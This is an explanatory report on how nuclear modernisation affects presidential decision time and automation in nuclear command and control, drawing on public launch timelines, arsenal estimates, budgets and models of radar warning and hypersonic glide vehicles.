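# How nuclear modernisation affects decision time and automation in nuclear command and control

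## Nuclear command and control, and what is being modernised

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, people, procedures and links through which a country's leaders receive warning of an attack and give or withhold nuclear orders. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that all nine continued to strengthen their arsenals in 2025. In the United States, the Pentagon is replacing missiles, submarines and bombers, as well as much of the equipment that would warn a president of an attack and carry orders to the crews.

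The worry about both parts of this work is that faster or less predictable weapons may leave leaders fewer minutes to judge a warning, and that governments may compensate by handing more of the judging to machines. Outsiders can check this only in part because all nine nuclear-armed governments keep their command systems secret, although the United States is the least secretive.

### What the system has to do

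By one estimate, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats, the American system has about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space. Nobody designed it as a whole. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a patchwork that separate military services built up over decades. In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), still the latest such review, American officials sorted its work into five functions:

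- Detection, warning and attack characterisation. Satellites and radars pick up a launch, and analysts work out who fired, how many missiles are coming and where they will land. The United States looks for confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, a practice known as dual phenomenology.
- Adaptive nuclear planning. Staffs write and revise the attack options from which a president would choose. Much of this happens in peacetime, under guidance that passes from the president through the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the commanders.
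- Decision-making conferencing, which means getting the president, advisers and commanders onto one secure call.
- Receiving and executing presidential orders. An authenticated message has to reach the crews in silos, submarines and aircraft, who then act on it.
- Management and direction of forces: assigning, training, moving and maintaining the weapons and their crews so that they can carry out an order at all.

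The Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters also lists five functions, worded differently but covering much the same activities. Cortino and Murphy point out that in a real crisis the functions would overlap, with people assessing, conferring and planning at once.

Nuclear command and control must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off by accident or without that order. These requirements are usually called positive and negative control (Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists). Measures that strengthen one can weaken the other. In 1961 the United States developed a missile-borne transmitter that would broadcast launch codes if leaders could not get orders out any other way. Such a device strengthens positive control, but it also adds another path for launch messages that must be guarded. Extra checks strengthen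 negative control but can weaken positive control, since each one takes time and may fail.

Read strictly, neither demand covers the case that matters most for decision time, in which a president orders a launch because of a false alarm. The order is valid, and a system that carries it out promptly has worked as intended. Protection against that mistake has to come from the quality of the warning, and from the time and willingness to doubt it.

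### Firing before or after the warheads land

Launch on warning means firing after sensors have detected an attack but before its warheads land. Riding out an attack means waiting until the warheads have landed before deciding whether to retaliate. A state can ride out a nuclear attack and still retaliate if it has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that would survive the attack and enough of a command system to direct them.

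How much each minute matters depends on whether leaders plan to launch on warning or ride out an attack. Under launch on warning, their decision window, the time they have to judge a warning and choose a response, is the incoming missile's flight time minus the time needed for detection, assessment, transmission of the order and the launch itself. If they ride out the attack, the missile's flight time no longer sets the deadline.

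American documents also use the phrase "launch under attack", which has two meanings. Many US sources use it for firing while the enemy's warheads are still in flight, which is the same as launch on warning. Other writers use it only for firing after the first detonations. The difference matters because a false alarm can set off a launch if the rule is to fire on sensor data, but not if the rule is to wait for an explosion. In 2022 the Department of Defense wrote that the United States can launch "under conditions of an ongoing nuclear attack", which fits either meaning. Whatever term a document uses, a launch before anything has landed is best classed as launch on warning.

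According to the same passage, the official American position is that the United States keeps the option to launch under attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy", and arranges its forces to withstand an initial attack. The sensors, procedures and alert crews that make a quick launch possible are still in place, and a president could use them.

Counterforce, the practice of aiming at an opponent's nuclear weapons and command system instead of its cities or economy, makes the option attractive. Silos do not move, so an attacker can target the intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) inside them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian.

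### Automation, machine learning and language models

"Automation" covers several technologies that fail in different ways. In fixed-rule automation, engineers write a rule and the machine applies it, for example by raising an alarm if an infrared signal exceeds a certain brightness and follows a certain path. The rule may be bad, but people can read it. In machine learning, a program derives its own rule from examples. It can find patterns that engineers would not have thought of, but it can also go wrong on cases unlike those examples, often without any sign that it has. This is a problem in nuclear command and control because nobody has data from a real large-scale nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the program on tests, exercises and simulations. Language models are machine-learning systems trained on very large bodies of text. They can summarise reports, answer questions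 and draft options, but they write just as fluently when the content is false.

Only fixed-rule automation has a long history in nuclear warning. In 1957 the United States and Canada completed the Distant Early Warning Line, fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic Circle that watched for Soviet bombers. At about the same time, the American SAGE system tied warning to air defence through what Cortino and Murphy call one of the first computer networks, which linked the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Radars built to detect ballistic missiles followed in 1961, and warning satellites in the 1970s. Modernisation will therefore not introduce automation into nuclear warning, which has used it for about seventy years. It is unclear how far machine learning, and now language models, will move from handling signals towards interpreting them and proposing what to do.

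Because the subject is so secret, there is little hard evidence of how NC3 systems use artificial intelligence today. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that artificial intelligence and machine learning already contribute to many of these systems. They add that analysts assume the main uses to be predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of forces, not launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. American interest is easier to establish. In a statement quoted by Hays, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that his command would use such tools "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

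### What each state is replacing

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest were mostly retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement. The total is still falling because those two countries are dismantling old warheads, but the number available for use is rising. 2025 was the ninth consecutive year of increase, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

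The warhead figures below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which is continually updated and now includes estimates for 2026. The information on programmes comes from the SIPRI chapter. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational aircraft. SSBNs are submarines that carry nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. A hypersonic glide vehicle carries a warhead and, after a rocket releases it, manoeuvres as it glides through the upper atmosphere, below the path of a ballistic missile.

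| State | Usable warheads | Of these, deployed | Main replacements and additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Yars and Sarmat ICBMs for Soviet-era missiles; Avangard glide vehicle; Borei-class SSBNs for the Delfin class |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Sentinel ICBM for Minuteman III; Columbia-class SSBNs for the Ohio class; B-21 bomber for the B-2A; sea-launched cruise missile; much of NC3 |
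| China | 620 | 34 | Three new silo fields; longer-range missiles on existing SSBNs; new SSBN and bomber; an early-warning system |
| France | 290 | 280 | M51.3 submarine missile; third-generation SSBN; hypersonic air-launched missile |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | Dreadnought-class SSBNs for the Vanguard class; Astraea warhead; F-35A aircraft for a NATO nuclear role |
| India | 190 | Possibly a few | Larger SSBNs with longer-range missiles; Agni-V missile with multiple warheads |
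| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Ababeel multiple-warhead missile; sea-based weapons, still in testing |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Jericho ballistic missiles, by outside assessments |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Hwasong-20 ICBM; glide vehicles; manoeuvrable medium-range missiles |

These numbers are uncertain. The head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 in March 2026, about 200 above the independent estimate, and Israel does not confirm that it has an arsenal. China matters more for decision time than its small deployed figure suggests. It has long stored warheads apart from missiles, which rules out a quick launch. The Pentagon now assesses that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos, and Kristensen and Korda think it possible, though unconfirmed, that some carry nuclear warheads during exercises.

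Much of this modernisation is late. The Sentinel missile is at least four years behind schedule and about 81 per cent over its original cost projection, so Minuteman III, which was due to retire in the mid-2030s, will stay in service until at least 2050. The first Columbia-class submarine is about 17 months behind. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has had more failed test launches than successful ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, expect further delays across the Russian programme. Any effect of modernisation on warning time will therefore be gradual, with old and new weapons in service side by side for decades.

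New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with 800 launchers in all. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said they would keep to those limits as long as the United States did.

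The treaty's end matters for decision time because both countries have missiles that could carry more warheads than they do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia put only five warheads on each of its heavy SS-18 missiles to stay under the cap. The United States puts one on each ICBM, which the Department of Defense defended in 2022 as reducing an adversary's incentive to strike first. Extra warheads would give either side more weapons for counterforce. The expiry also ended treaty declarations as a source of data, although Kristensen and colleagues note that the two governments had already stopped exchanging public figures in 2023.

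### What the United States is paying

The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year. That is 25 per cent more than the office's estimate for 2023 to 2032, made two years earlier. The total includes $357 billion to operate and sustain the forces, $309 billion for new delivery systems and their weapons, $72 billion for the weapons laboratories' facilities, and $129 billion for the cost growth that is usual in such programmes.

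The budget office expects modernising command, communications and early-warning systems to cost $79 billion. Its $154 billion figure for NC3, which the Congressional Research Service cites, also includes the cost of keeping existing systems running, and is about a sixth of the ten-year total. Both figures are based on plans the administration sent to Congress in March 2024, so they exclude later additions.

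For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for a new airborne command post, $1.3 billion for hardened communications satellites and $1.2 billion for the aircraft that relay orders to submarines. These programmes would keep a president connected to the forces after an attack has begun, which makes it more feasible to wait out an attack before responding. Kadlec (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence, told Congress that NC3 modernisation concentrates on survivability, endurance and redundancy; he did not list speed. The largest request was for tracking missiles from space, with $3.5 billion in ordinary funds and $9.4 billion from a separate budget law. Better tracking can give a president earlier and firmer warning, and it can also make a launch on warning easier to carry out.

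### From new weapons to less judgement

The worry about decision time is that new weapons will arrive sooner, or by paths that sensors track less well, making warning shorter or more doubtful. Leaders and commanders would then want faster assessment and faster options, and would rely on machines to provide them. As machines took over more of the sorting and interpreting of information, human judgement would count for less in the decision.

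Any step in this argument could be wrong. In 2022 the Department of Defense said that there would be time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. If that is right, the demand for speed comes from a narrow set of cases. Automation may also have a more ordinary cause than missile flight times. Many NC3 components began as analogue equipment, and Hays describes a shift to digital systems that is under way regardless. Faster processing also need not reduce the role of people. If a computer finishes in one minute an assessment that used to take three, the president could have two more minutes to think, provided that nobody else in the process uses them.

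The chain also depends on policy, and it applies most strongly to a government that plans to launch before incoming warheads land. A government that was prepared to wait, and was confident that enough of its forces and command system would survive, would have much less use for the minutes a faster computer saves.

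## The minutes between a detected launch and a decision

Outside analysts have estimated how long each step would take in a large Russian missile attack on the United States, from the first launch to the American reply. Blair (2019) set out one such timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, written for Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, assumed that the president would want to launch on warning. His figures are informed estimates because much of the operational detail is secret.

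### Who can give the order

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted it as policy. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. If the president dies or cannot act, the authority passes down the legal line of succession.

A US president's launch order needs no one else's approval, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule it. Officers have to obey it if it is legal. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, has no part in authorising a launch. General Mark Milley, then chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication but not in the chain of command.

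This arrangement saves time, since no one else has to agree to the president's decision. But warning teams, commanders and advisers must get what they know to one person, who may be asleep or in a car when the missiles are launched.

### From the first infrared signal to the launch

About a minute after launch, infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket exhausts. Ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command in Nebraska, to the Pentagon's war room, and to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian warning organisation in Colorado. By minute four, the teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. They weigh the satellite data alongside any other intelligence and the state of relations with the country that launched.

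If their confidence is medium or high, officials start bringing the president and advisers onto a secure call, for which Blair allows up to five minutes. This normally happens in stages. Hays describes a series of threat conferences, each with its own script. In the first, participants assess the warning data. In a missile attack conference, they confirm the details and coordinate the response, and in a last conference they oversee the sending of orders. Knight-Boyle, who uses different names, writes that officials discuss the threat with the president in an emergency conference, and that the officer in charge of the war room opens a formal nuclear decision conference once the president wants to talk about nuclear strikes.

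The stages give officials several chances to stop a false alarm before it reaches the president. In 1979, for example, they held a threat assessment conference over a mistaken warning but did not go on to a missile attack conference. However, Knight-Boyle expects that commanders would bring the president in immediately in a massive surprise attack, which would leave the fewest prior checks in the case with the least time.

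The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and about ten other senior advisers and commanders join the call if they can reach a line in time, but Blair reports that some have failed to do so in exercises and real events. Those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

At minute nine, the head of Strategic Command has about one minute to explain the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, and to recommend a response. The options come from a book of prepared plans, which a military aide keeps near the president at all times in a briefcase known as the football. Planners simplified the book after President Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision. A president can ask for an option that is not in the book, but planners could prepare only a small strike quickly. A new plan for hundreds of weapons would take too long, partly because lawyers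 have to review it.

Between minutes ten and fifteen, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight. Knight-Boyle lists five radar sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, with a range of about 3,000 miles. The radars provide the second confirmation that dual phenomenology requires, and computers use the data to refine the predicted points of impact. In Blair's timeline the president deliberates from minute ten to minute seventeen, so a president who decided quickly could give the order before the radars had confirmed the attack.

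Once the president has chosen, an officer in the war room asks for a code from a card known as the biscuit. The code proves that the caller is the president but does not unlock any weapon. The war room then turns the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that crews need to authenticate the order and unlock the missiles. In Blair's timeline, this message goes out between minutes eighteen and twenty, while Knight-Boyle writes that the war room could do it in one minute.

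Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes. The two-officer crews of the silo-based ICBMs enter the plan number, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals by minute twenty-two. The missiles then leave their silos over a pre-programmed five minutes, and nobody can recall them. The first Russian warheads land at about minute twenty-seven and the last at about minute thirty.

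### The time budget

A full sum for the decision window also has to include conferencing and safe escape:

**Decision window = flight time − (detection + assessment + conferencing + transmission + launch + safe escape)**

Conferencing here includes finding the president and giving the briefing. Transmission includes the crews' work before launch and the checks on the president's identity. Safe escape is the time a missile needs after leaving its silo to get clear of the explosions of incoming warheads.

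| Step | Minutes after the Russian launch, from Blair | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by satellite | 0–1 | 1 |
| First assessment | 1–4 | 3 |
| Conferencing: reaching the president and advisers, then the briefing | 4–10 | 6 |
| President's deliberation | 10–17 | 7 |
| Transmission: identity check and sending the order | 17–20 | 3 |
| Transmission: crews check the order and prepare the missiles | 20–22 | 2 |
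| Launch of the silo missiles | 22–27 | 5 |
| Safe escape | 27–30 | 3 at most |

For a 30-minute ICBM flight, 30 − (1 + 3 + 6 + 5 + 5 + 3) leaves seven minutes.

The three minutes for safe escape are the least certain item. Blair gives no separate figure for it, and the three minutes are the gap between the last American launch and the last Russian impacts. The first warheads land as the last American missiles leave, so some of those missiles might have no margin. A planner who wanted a margin for every missile would have to take the time from the president's seven minutes.

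Missiles fired from submarines near the American coast could arrive in about half the time, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same steps take 23 minutes, eight more than a 15-minute flight allows, so the warheads would land before the procedure was finished even if the president decided instantly. Reaching the president at once would save five minutes, and accepting no margin for safe escape would save three more. Those savings would only make up the eight minutes, so the president could hear the briefing and approve a launch but would have no time to think about it.

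An attacker could aim submarine missiles at Washington and ICBMs at the silos. The silos would then still not be hit for about thirty minutes, but an order from a president who stayed in Washington would have to leave within fifteen. In Blair's timeline, detecting and assessing the attack, holding the conference and sending the order take thirteen minutes, which would leave the president two minutes to decide.

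### Why the published estimates differ

*Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, by Lewis, has a much shorter decision window for the same 30-minute flight. Its timeline, published on the website of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, leaves the president two to three minutes at best to decide.

Much of the gap may arise because Lewis and Blair start counting at different points. Lewis subtracts the time it takes to establish that an attack is under way, including the check for a false alarm. Blair starts the president's seven minutes at minute ten, when the radars have only begun to detect the missiles. If the radars do not finish confirming the attack until minute fifteen, Blair's figures leave the president two minutes to deliberate with both kinds of evidence. That is close to Lewis's answer, although other assumptions could produce the same gap.

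The length of the window also depends on which event is treated as the deadline. The Congressional Research Service quotes Blair elsewhere as saying that the war room would carry out the order in about a minute and that Minuteman missiles would fire in two. With those figures, a 30-minute flight leaves a window of seventeen minutes if the deadline is the departure of the first missile. Most of the force would still be in its silos at that point, so this figure is a poor guide to whether a launch on warning would succeed. The window shrinks to seven minutes if the calculation allows for slower transmission, the full five-minute salvo and a margin for escape.

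The time available would also depend on circumstances. Radars detect a missile sooner or later depending on where it was launched. In a crisis the president might already be with advisers, which would remove most of the five minutes for gathering them, while a president who was travelling could take longer to connect. The Congressional Research Service reports a general estimate of less than ten minutes, which is compatible with both timelines. That is a fair summary for the ICBM case, but the evidence is not enough to choose between two minutes and seven.

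### What the Institute for Defense Analyses found

In its defence act for fiscal year 2019, Congress ordered a study of the benefits and risks of giving the president more time to decide. The House of Representatives had originally wanted a narrower study, on reducing the role of launch under attack in American planning, but agreed to the broader one in a compromise with the Senate. The Pentagon assigned the study to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre.

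Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, reviewed government documents and interviewed 33 experts, including retired heads of Strategic Command and current and former officials from the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department. They developed options for easing the time pressure, tested them in a workshop, and then ran two table-top exercises in which participants talked through a plausible crisis. The study is well informed about procedure but weaker on how political leaders would behave. The team acknowledged that further research should include more input from former senior political leaders and the intelligence agencies, and described many of its own conclusions as subjective.

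The team distinguished three situations in which a president might want to use nuclear weapons quickly:

- An adversary has used nuclear weapons in a regional war, and the president considers a nuclear reply to deter further strikes. The team thought this the most likely of the three, and the president would have hours or days.
- The president wants to destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons before they are fired. The time could be minutes or hours if there is explicit warning, but often the intelligence would be too ambiguous to set a clear deadline.
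- American forces, or the command system, are about to be destroyed. This is the launch-on-warning case, with only minutes to decide. The team thought it the least likely and the most dangerous.

Chambers and colleagues described officials going back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, and objected to the usual picture of a straight, fast path from warning to launch. In their description, a nuclear strike is one possible result and not the default. A president can always wait for more information. This describes slower situations well, but it does not refute Blair's arithmetic, because the team also concluded that the president would have a limited number of minutes in a massive attack on American nuclear forces.

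They were less worried than many critics about a launch with no attack under way, and called the probability of a massive American ICBM strike in those circumstances extremely low. They saw a greater risk in a real war, where a hurried president might misread the adversary's intentions or likely response. They also counted the opposite mistake, failing to order a strike in time when it would have helped. Some critics would not call that a mistake, and how much weight one gives it affects whether a fast procedure seems worth its dangers.

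Lack of practice also added to the pressure. Military staffs exercise the system routinely, but most of the senior advisers who would be on the call have had little exposure to it. If an adviser needs two of seven minutes to learn how the conference works, the president has less time to decide. The team found that officials had made some progress by rewriting the conference scripts to sound more like a conversation and less like an interrogation, and by training military aides to give the president more help.

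The team concluded that the United States should keep the ability to launch promptly, because it complicates an adversary's planning, and should instead prepare better and make its forces and command links more survivable.

### Where software could save time

Better sensors would add little to the decision window in a large attack because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. Chambers and colleagues judged that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. In Blair's timeline, satellites take one minute to detect a launch, so faster detection could add at most one minute.

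Software could help more between minute one and minute ten. It could combine data from several satellites and compare them with known launches, which might shorten the three minutes of assessment. It could also connect the conference automatically, though advisers would still have to answer. A clear display could help a president understand a one-minute briefing, and in 2019 the Air Force was already leading the development of such a tool. Hays argues that well-designed artificial intelligence could make warning data clearer, leaving time for longer conferences with more people.

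Software could save less time in the later steps. The war room may already need only a minute to send the order. Faster software could check the codes sooner, but people make those checks so that no single error or person can start a launch. Software that assesses warnings would not change the pre-programmed five-minute salvo, the incoming missile's speed or the time an American missile needs to escape.

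Software also cannot bring the missiles within radar range any sooner. If faster assessment and conferencing put the president on the line at minute five instead of minute ten, the decision window would grow from seven minutes to twelve, but all of the extra time would come before radar confirmation, when the president has only satellite data. The president would have longer to think and ask questions, which is useful if the president then waits for the radars. It could be harmful if the people on the call took an early, confident assessment as a reason to decide early.

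### Which weapons face the deadline

The deadline in the formula applies only if leaders want to fire silo missiles before the warheads land. American submarines need about fifteen minutes to launch after they receive the order. Even if a president orders a launch on warning, their first missiles therefore leave at minute thirty-five at the earliest in Blair's timeline, after the Russian warheads have landed. Bombers based in the United States begin to release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch.

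A president does not have to use submarines or bombers before an attack lands, because submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can leave their bases if there is enough warning. Silo missiles cannot move, and Chambers and colleagues concluded that in practice the pressure to fire before destruction would fall mostly on them. That pressure would also depend on the size of the attack. If an adversary attacked only a few silos, hundreds of ICBMs would survive along with the submarines and bombers, and a president would have little reason to hurry. Only Russia had enough weapons to consider destroying most of the American force, and the team thought Russia would almost certainly fail unless it could find the submarines at sea.

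A president who is willing to lose the silo missiles can let the thirty minutes pass without ordering a launch. The Congressional Research Service notes that American war plans probably include both prompt and delayed responses, and that the prompt options may no longer dominate as they may have during the Cold War.

If an attack threatens the president and other leaders, the president may want to give an order before being killed or cut off from the forces, even if the submarines are safe. Chambers and colleagues considered this the most worrying threat to decision time, especially if the attack came from cruise missiles or hypersonic glide vehicles, which existing radars and satellites are poorly placed to detect. Blair expected that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast would probably go undetected for their whole flight. In that case, the president would have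 no warning and therefore no time to decide before impact.

In this case, a few extra minutes of warning could matter a great deal, because the president could use them to escape. But they would reduce the pressure to launch only if the president also trusted that the command links would survive and that a successor could order a launch if necessary.

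## How new delivery systems change warning time

A missile can leave leaders with less time because it reaches its target sooner, because sensors detect it later, or because nobody can tell where it is going until late in its flight, which makes the assessment slower or less reliable. Claims that a weapon "cuts warning time" often don't distinguish between these effects, though a weapon can have one without the others. A cruise missile, for example, can take more than an hour to arrive and still give less warning than an ICBM if sensors detect it late.

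Leaders may also get warning before a launch. Gronlund and Wright's study of submarine-launched ballistic missiles, *Depressed Trajectory SLBMs* (1992), distinguishes tactical warning, which shows that an attack is under way, from strategic warning, which shows that a state is preparing one. New weapons can reduce either kind.

### ICBMs on ordinary paths

Replacing an old ICBM with a new one barely changes the flight time. After its engines stop, a ballistic missile coasts under gravity for a time that depends largely on the distance and the shape of its path. The standard path is the minimum-energy trajectory, which needs the least energy to cover a given distance. On an intercontinental flight, it rises more than 1,000 km above the Earth. In *A Simulation of Minuteman Trajectories*, Baylor (2016) calculated that the Minuteman I, an American ICBM of the 1960s, would climb to about 1,640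 km on its longest flight and begin to re-enter the atmosphere just over 35 minutes after launch. Blair's figure of thirty minutes fits a somewhat shorter flight of the same kind.

The new American, Russian and Chinese ICBMs will travel the same distances as the missiles they replace or join, so on standard paths their flights will take about as long. Russia carries some of its Yars missiles on trucks, which makes them harder to find and destroy before launch. After launch, satellites detect their exhaust as easily as that of silo missiles, and computers can estimate where they will land because their paths are predictable.

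### Solid fuel and the signs of preparation

North Korea's older ICBMs burn corrosive liquid propellants that make a loaded missile dangerous to move, so crews have usually filled the tanks shortly before launch. Fuelling takes time and brings trucks to the site, where satellites or aircraft may spot them. North Korea flew its first solid-fuel ICBM, the Hwasong-18, in April 2023 and a second type, the Hwasong-19, in October 2024. The Hwasong-20, which Kristensen and Korda list among the country's current programmes, also uses solid fuel. Workers cast solid propellant into the missile at the factory, so a crew can drive it out of a tunnel, raise it and fire it within minutes.

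These changes reduce the strategic warning before a launch, but they don't shorten the missile's flight or hide the launch from infrared satellites. A president who knew that North Korea was fuelling missiles could already be with advisers when one took off. Losing that warning may matter more to South Korea, which plans to strike North Korean missiles before launch if an attack looks imminent. With fewer signs of an attack, its leaders would have less time to decide whether to strike first and weaker evidence that they needed to.

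Some signs of an attack remain even with solid fuel, because launchers still have to leave their shelters and the attack would probably follow a crisis that everyone could see. Liquid fuel does not always provide a reliable signal either, since some countries store liquid-fuel missiles with their tanks already full, and North Korea said in 2021 that it was moving towards sealed fuel tanks of that kind. Although the Minuteman has used solid fuel since the 1960s, warning time is now changing because a state whose launches used to come with visible preparation is losing that delay.

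### Submarine missiles fired from close in

A submarine can cut a missile's flight time by moving closer to its target. In Gronlund and Wright's model, the American Trident II missile takes 29.2 minutes to fly 7,400 km on a standard path, and 12.5 minutes to fly 1,850 km.

A submarine can cut warning time further by firing on a depressed trajectory, which uses a missile's spare energy to fly a lower, flatter path. In Gronlund and Wright's model, a Trident II on such a path covers 1,850 km in about seven minutes and 3,000 km in about ten. Over the shorter distance it peaks at about 120 km instead of 450 km, so radars near the target would detect it later. Gronlund and Wright chose the Trident II because it was the most advanced submarine missile in service, so their figures are a better guide to what is physically possible than to what a Russian or Chinese missile would do.

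At the time of the study, experts assumed that the United States would need about ten minutes after a submarine launch to fire its ICBMs in reply. That estimate included no time for a decision and probably none for radar confirmation. A seven-minute flight would therefore have left no time to decide. It would also have caught many bombers on the ground, since crews on runway alert needed seven to ten minutes to get airborne. The United States ended that alert in 1991.

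Warheads are less accurate on the lower flight path. In the model, they scatter by about 130 metres along the line of flight on a standard 7,400 km path, but by 1.3 to 2.4 km on the 1,850 km path that peaks at 120 km. That is accurate enough to attack an airfield, but Gronlund and Wright concluded that attacking hardened targets such as silos would require manoeuvring warheads.

Analysts have long doubted that anyone would choose to flatten a missile's path to shorten its flight. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that Soviet commanders who wanted shorter flights might move a small group of submarines closer to the United States, but would still fire their missiles on standard paths. That estimate is more than forty years old, and governments do not publish the missile paths in their war plans, but it is consistent with the flight times. Moving a submarine from 7,400 km to 1,850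 km from its target saves almost seventeen minutes without the loss of accuracy that a flattened path causes, while flattening the path at 1,850 km saves only another five.

### How far a ground radar can reach

A ground radar cannot detect anything below its horizon, because the Earth is in the way. At the limit, the line from the radar to the missile just touches the Earth's surface and forms a right angle with the Earth's radius. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the distance:

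**d = √(2Rh + h²)**

Here d is the distance from the radar to the missile, R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and h is the missile's altitude. For a missile at 40 km, d = √(509,680 + 1,600), or about 715 km. For a missile at 1,000 km, d = √(12,742,000 + 1,000,000), or about 3,700 km.

The warning time from a radar at the target is roughly the distance at which the missile rises above the radar's horizon, divided by the missile's speed. This assumes that the speed is constant and that the radar is powerful enough to detect the missile at that distance.

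| Object | Altitude | Radar horizon | Assumed speed | Radar warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM warhead | 1,000 km | 3,700 km | 6 km/s | 10 minutes |
| Warhead in low orbit | 150 km | 1,390 km | 7.6 km/s | 3 minutes |
| Fast glide vehicle | 40 km | 715 km | 4 km/s | 3 minutes |
| Glide vehicle near the end of its range | 26 km | 575 km | 1.6 km/s | 6 minutes |
| Cruise missile | 50 metres | 25 km | 0.25 km/s | Under 2 minutes |

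Radars closer to the attacker, such as the one in Greenland, can detect ICBMs several minutes earlier, but they help less against glide vehicles. A glide vehicle that passed directly over a forward radar at an altitude of 40 km and a speed of 4 km/s would be in view for about six minutes before dropping back below the horizon.

Glide vehicles could leave a president too little time to confirm an attack with both satellites and radar, a check known as dual phenomenology, before launching silo missiles. In Blair's timeline, sending the order and launching these missiles takes ten minutes. If radar confirmed the attack only three minutes before the glide vehicles arrived, the president would have to choose between launching on satellite data alone and riding out the attack.

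### Do hypersonic weapons arrive sooner?

Hypersonic weapons fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). ICBM warheads are hypersonic too. A glide vehicle launches on a similar rocket and starts at a similar speed, but the air then slows it down. This weakens the common claim that hypersonic weapons arrive in "a fraction of the time" ICBMs take. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* collects examples of this claim, and of the claim that the weapons are "nearly invisible" to warning systems.

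Tracy and Wright (2021) tested the claim with a computer model in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*. They based their glide vehicle on the HTV-2, an experimental American design, and put it on the same rocket as a ballistic missile of equal payload. The glide vehicle started gliding ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 6.1 km/s. A vehicle that starts gliding at 6 km/s loses half its speed to drag over the next 6,000 km.

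Tracy and Wright modelled a hypersonic glide vehicle over distances of about 6,000 to 8,500 km. It was slower than a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory and modestly faster than one on a standard trajectory. They concluded that hypersonic weapons were unlikely to reduce response time meaningfully.

The conclusion is stronger than the result supports. *Hypersonic Weapons*, a later article by the same pair (Wright and Tracy, 2023), gives a glide-time formula that allows a rough estimate of the time saved. With the HTV-2's figures, the glide vehicle takes about 24 minutes to fly 7,400 km, while the modelled Trident II takes 29 minutes on a standard path. The estimate is rough because the two times come from different models. But five minutes is most of the seven that Blair estimates the president would have to decide. If Russia's ballistic missiles would fly standard paths, a glide vehicle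 could take away a large part of the decision window at that distance.

The time saved also depends on distance. At 10,000 km, the formula gives a flight time of about 37 minutes, because drag has by then slowed the glide vehicle to about 2 km/s. A ballistic missile on a standard path takes about 34 minutes. A glide vehicle that started faster would arrive sooner, so the model is hard to apply to Avangard, the Russian glide vehicle deployed with nuclear warheads on SS-19 missiles. Avangard reportedly exceeds Mach 20, but Wright and Tracy (2023) note in *Hypersonic Weapons-Part 1* that its real capabilities are unknown.

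At shorter distances, the most useful comparison for a glide vehicle is a ballistic missile with a manoeuvring warhead. Wright and Tracy found that a glide vehicle slowing to Mach 5 before its final dive takes about 20 per cent longer to travel 1,000 km than such a missile flying a somewhat flattened path, and about 30 per cent longer to travel 2,000 to 3,000 km.

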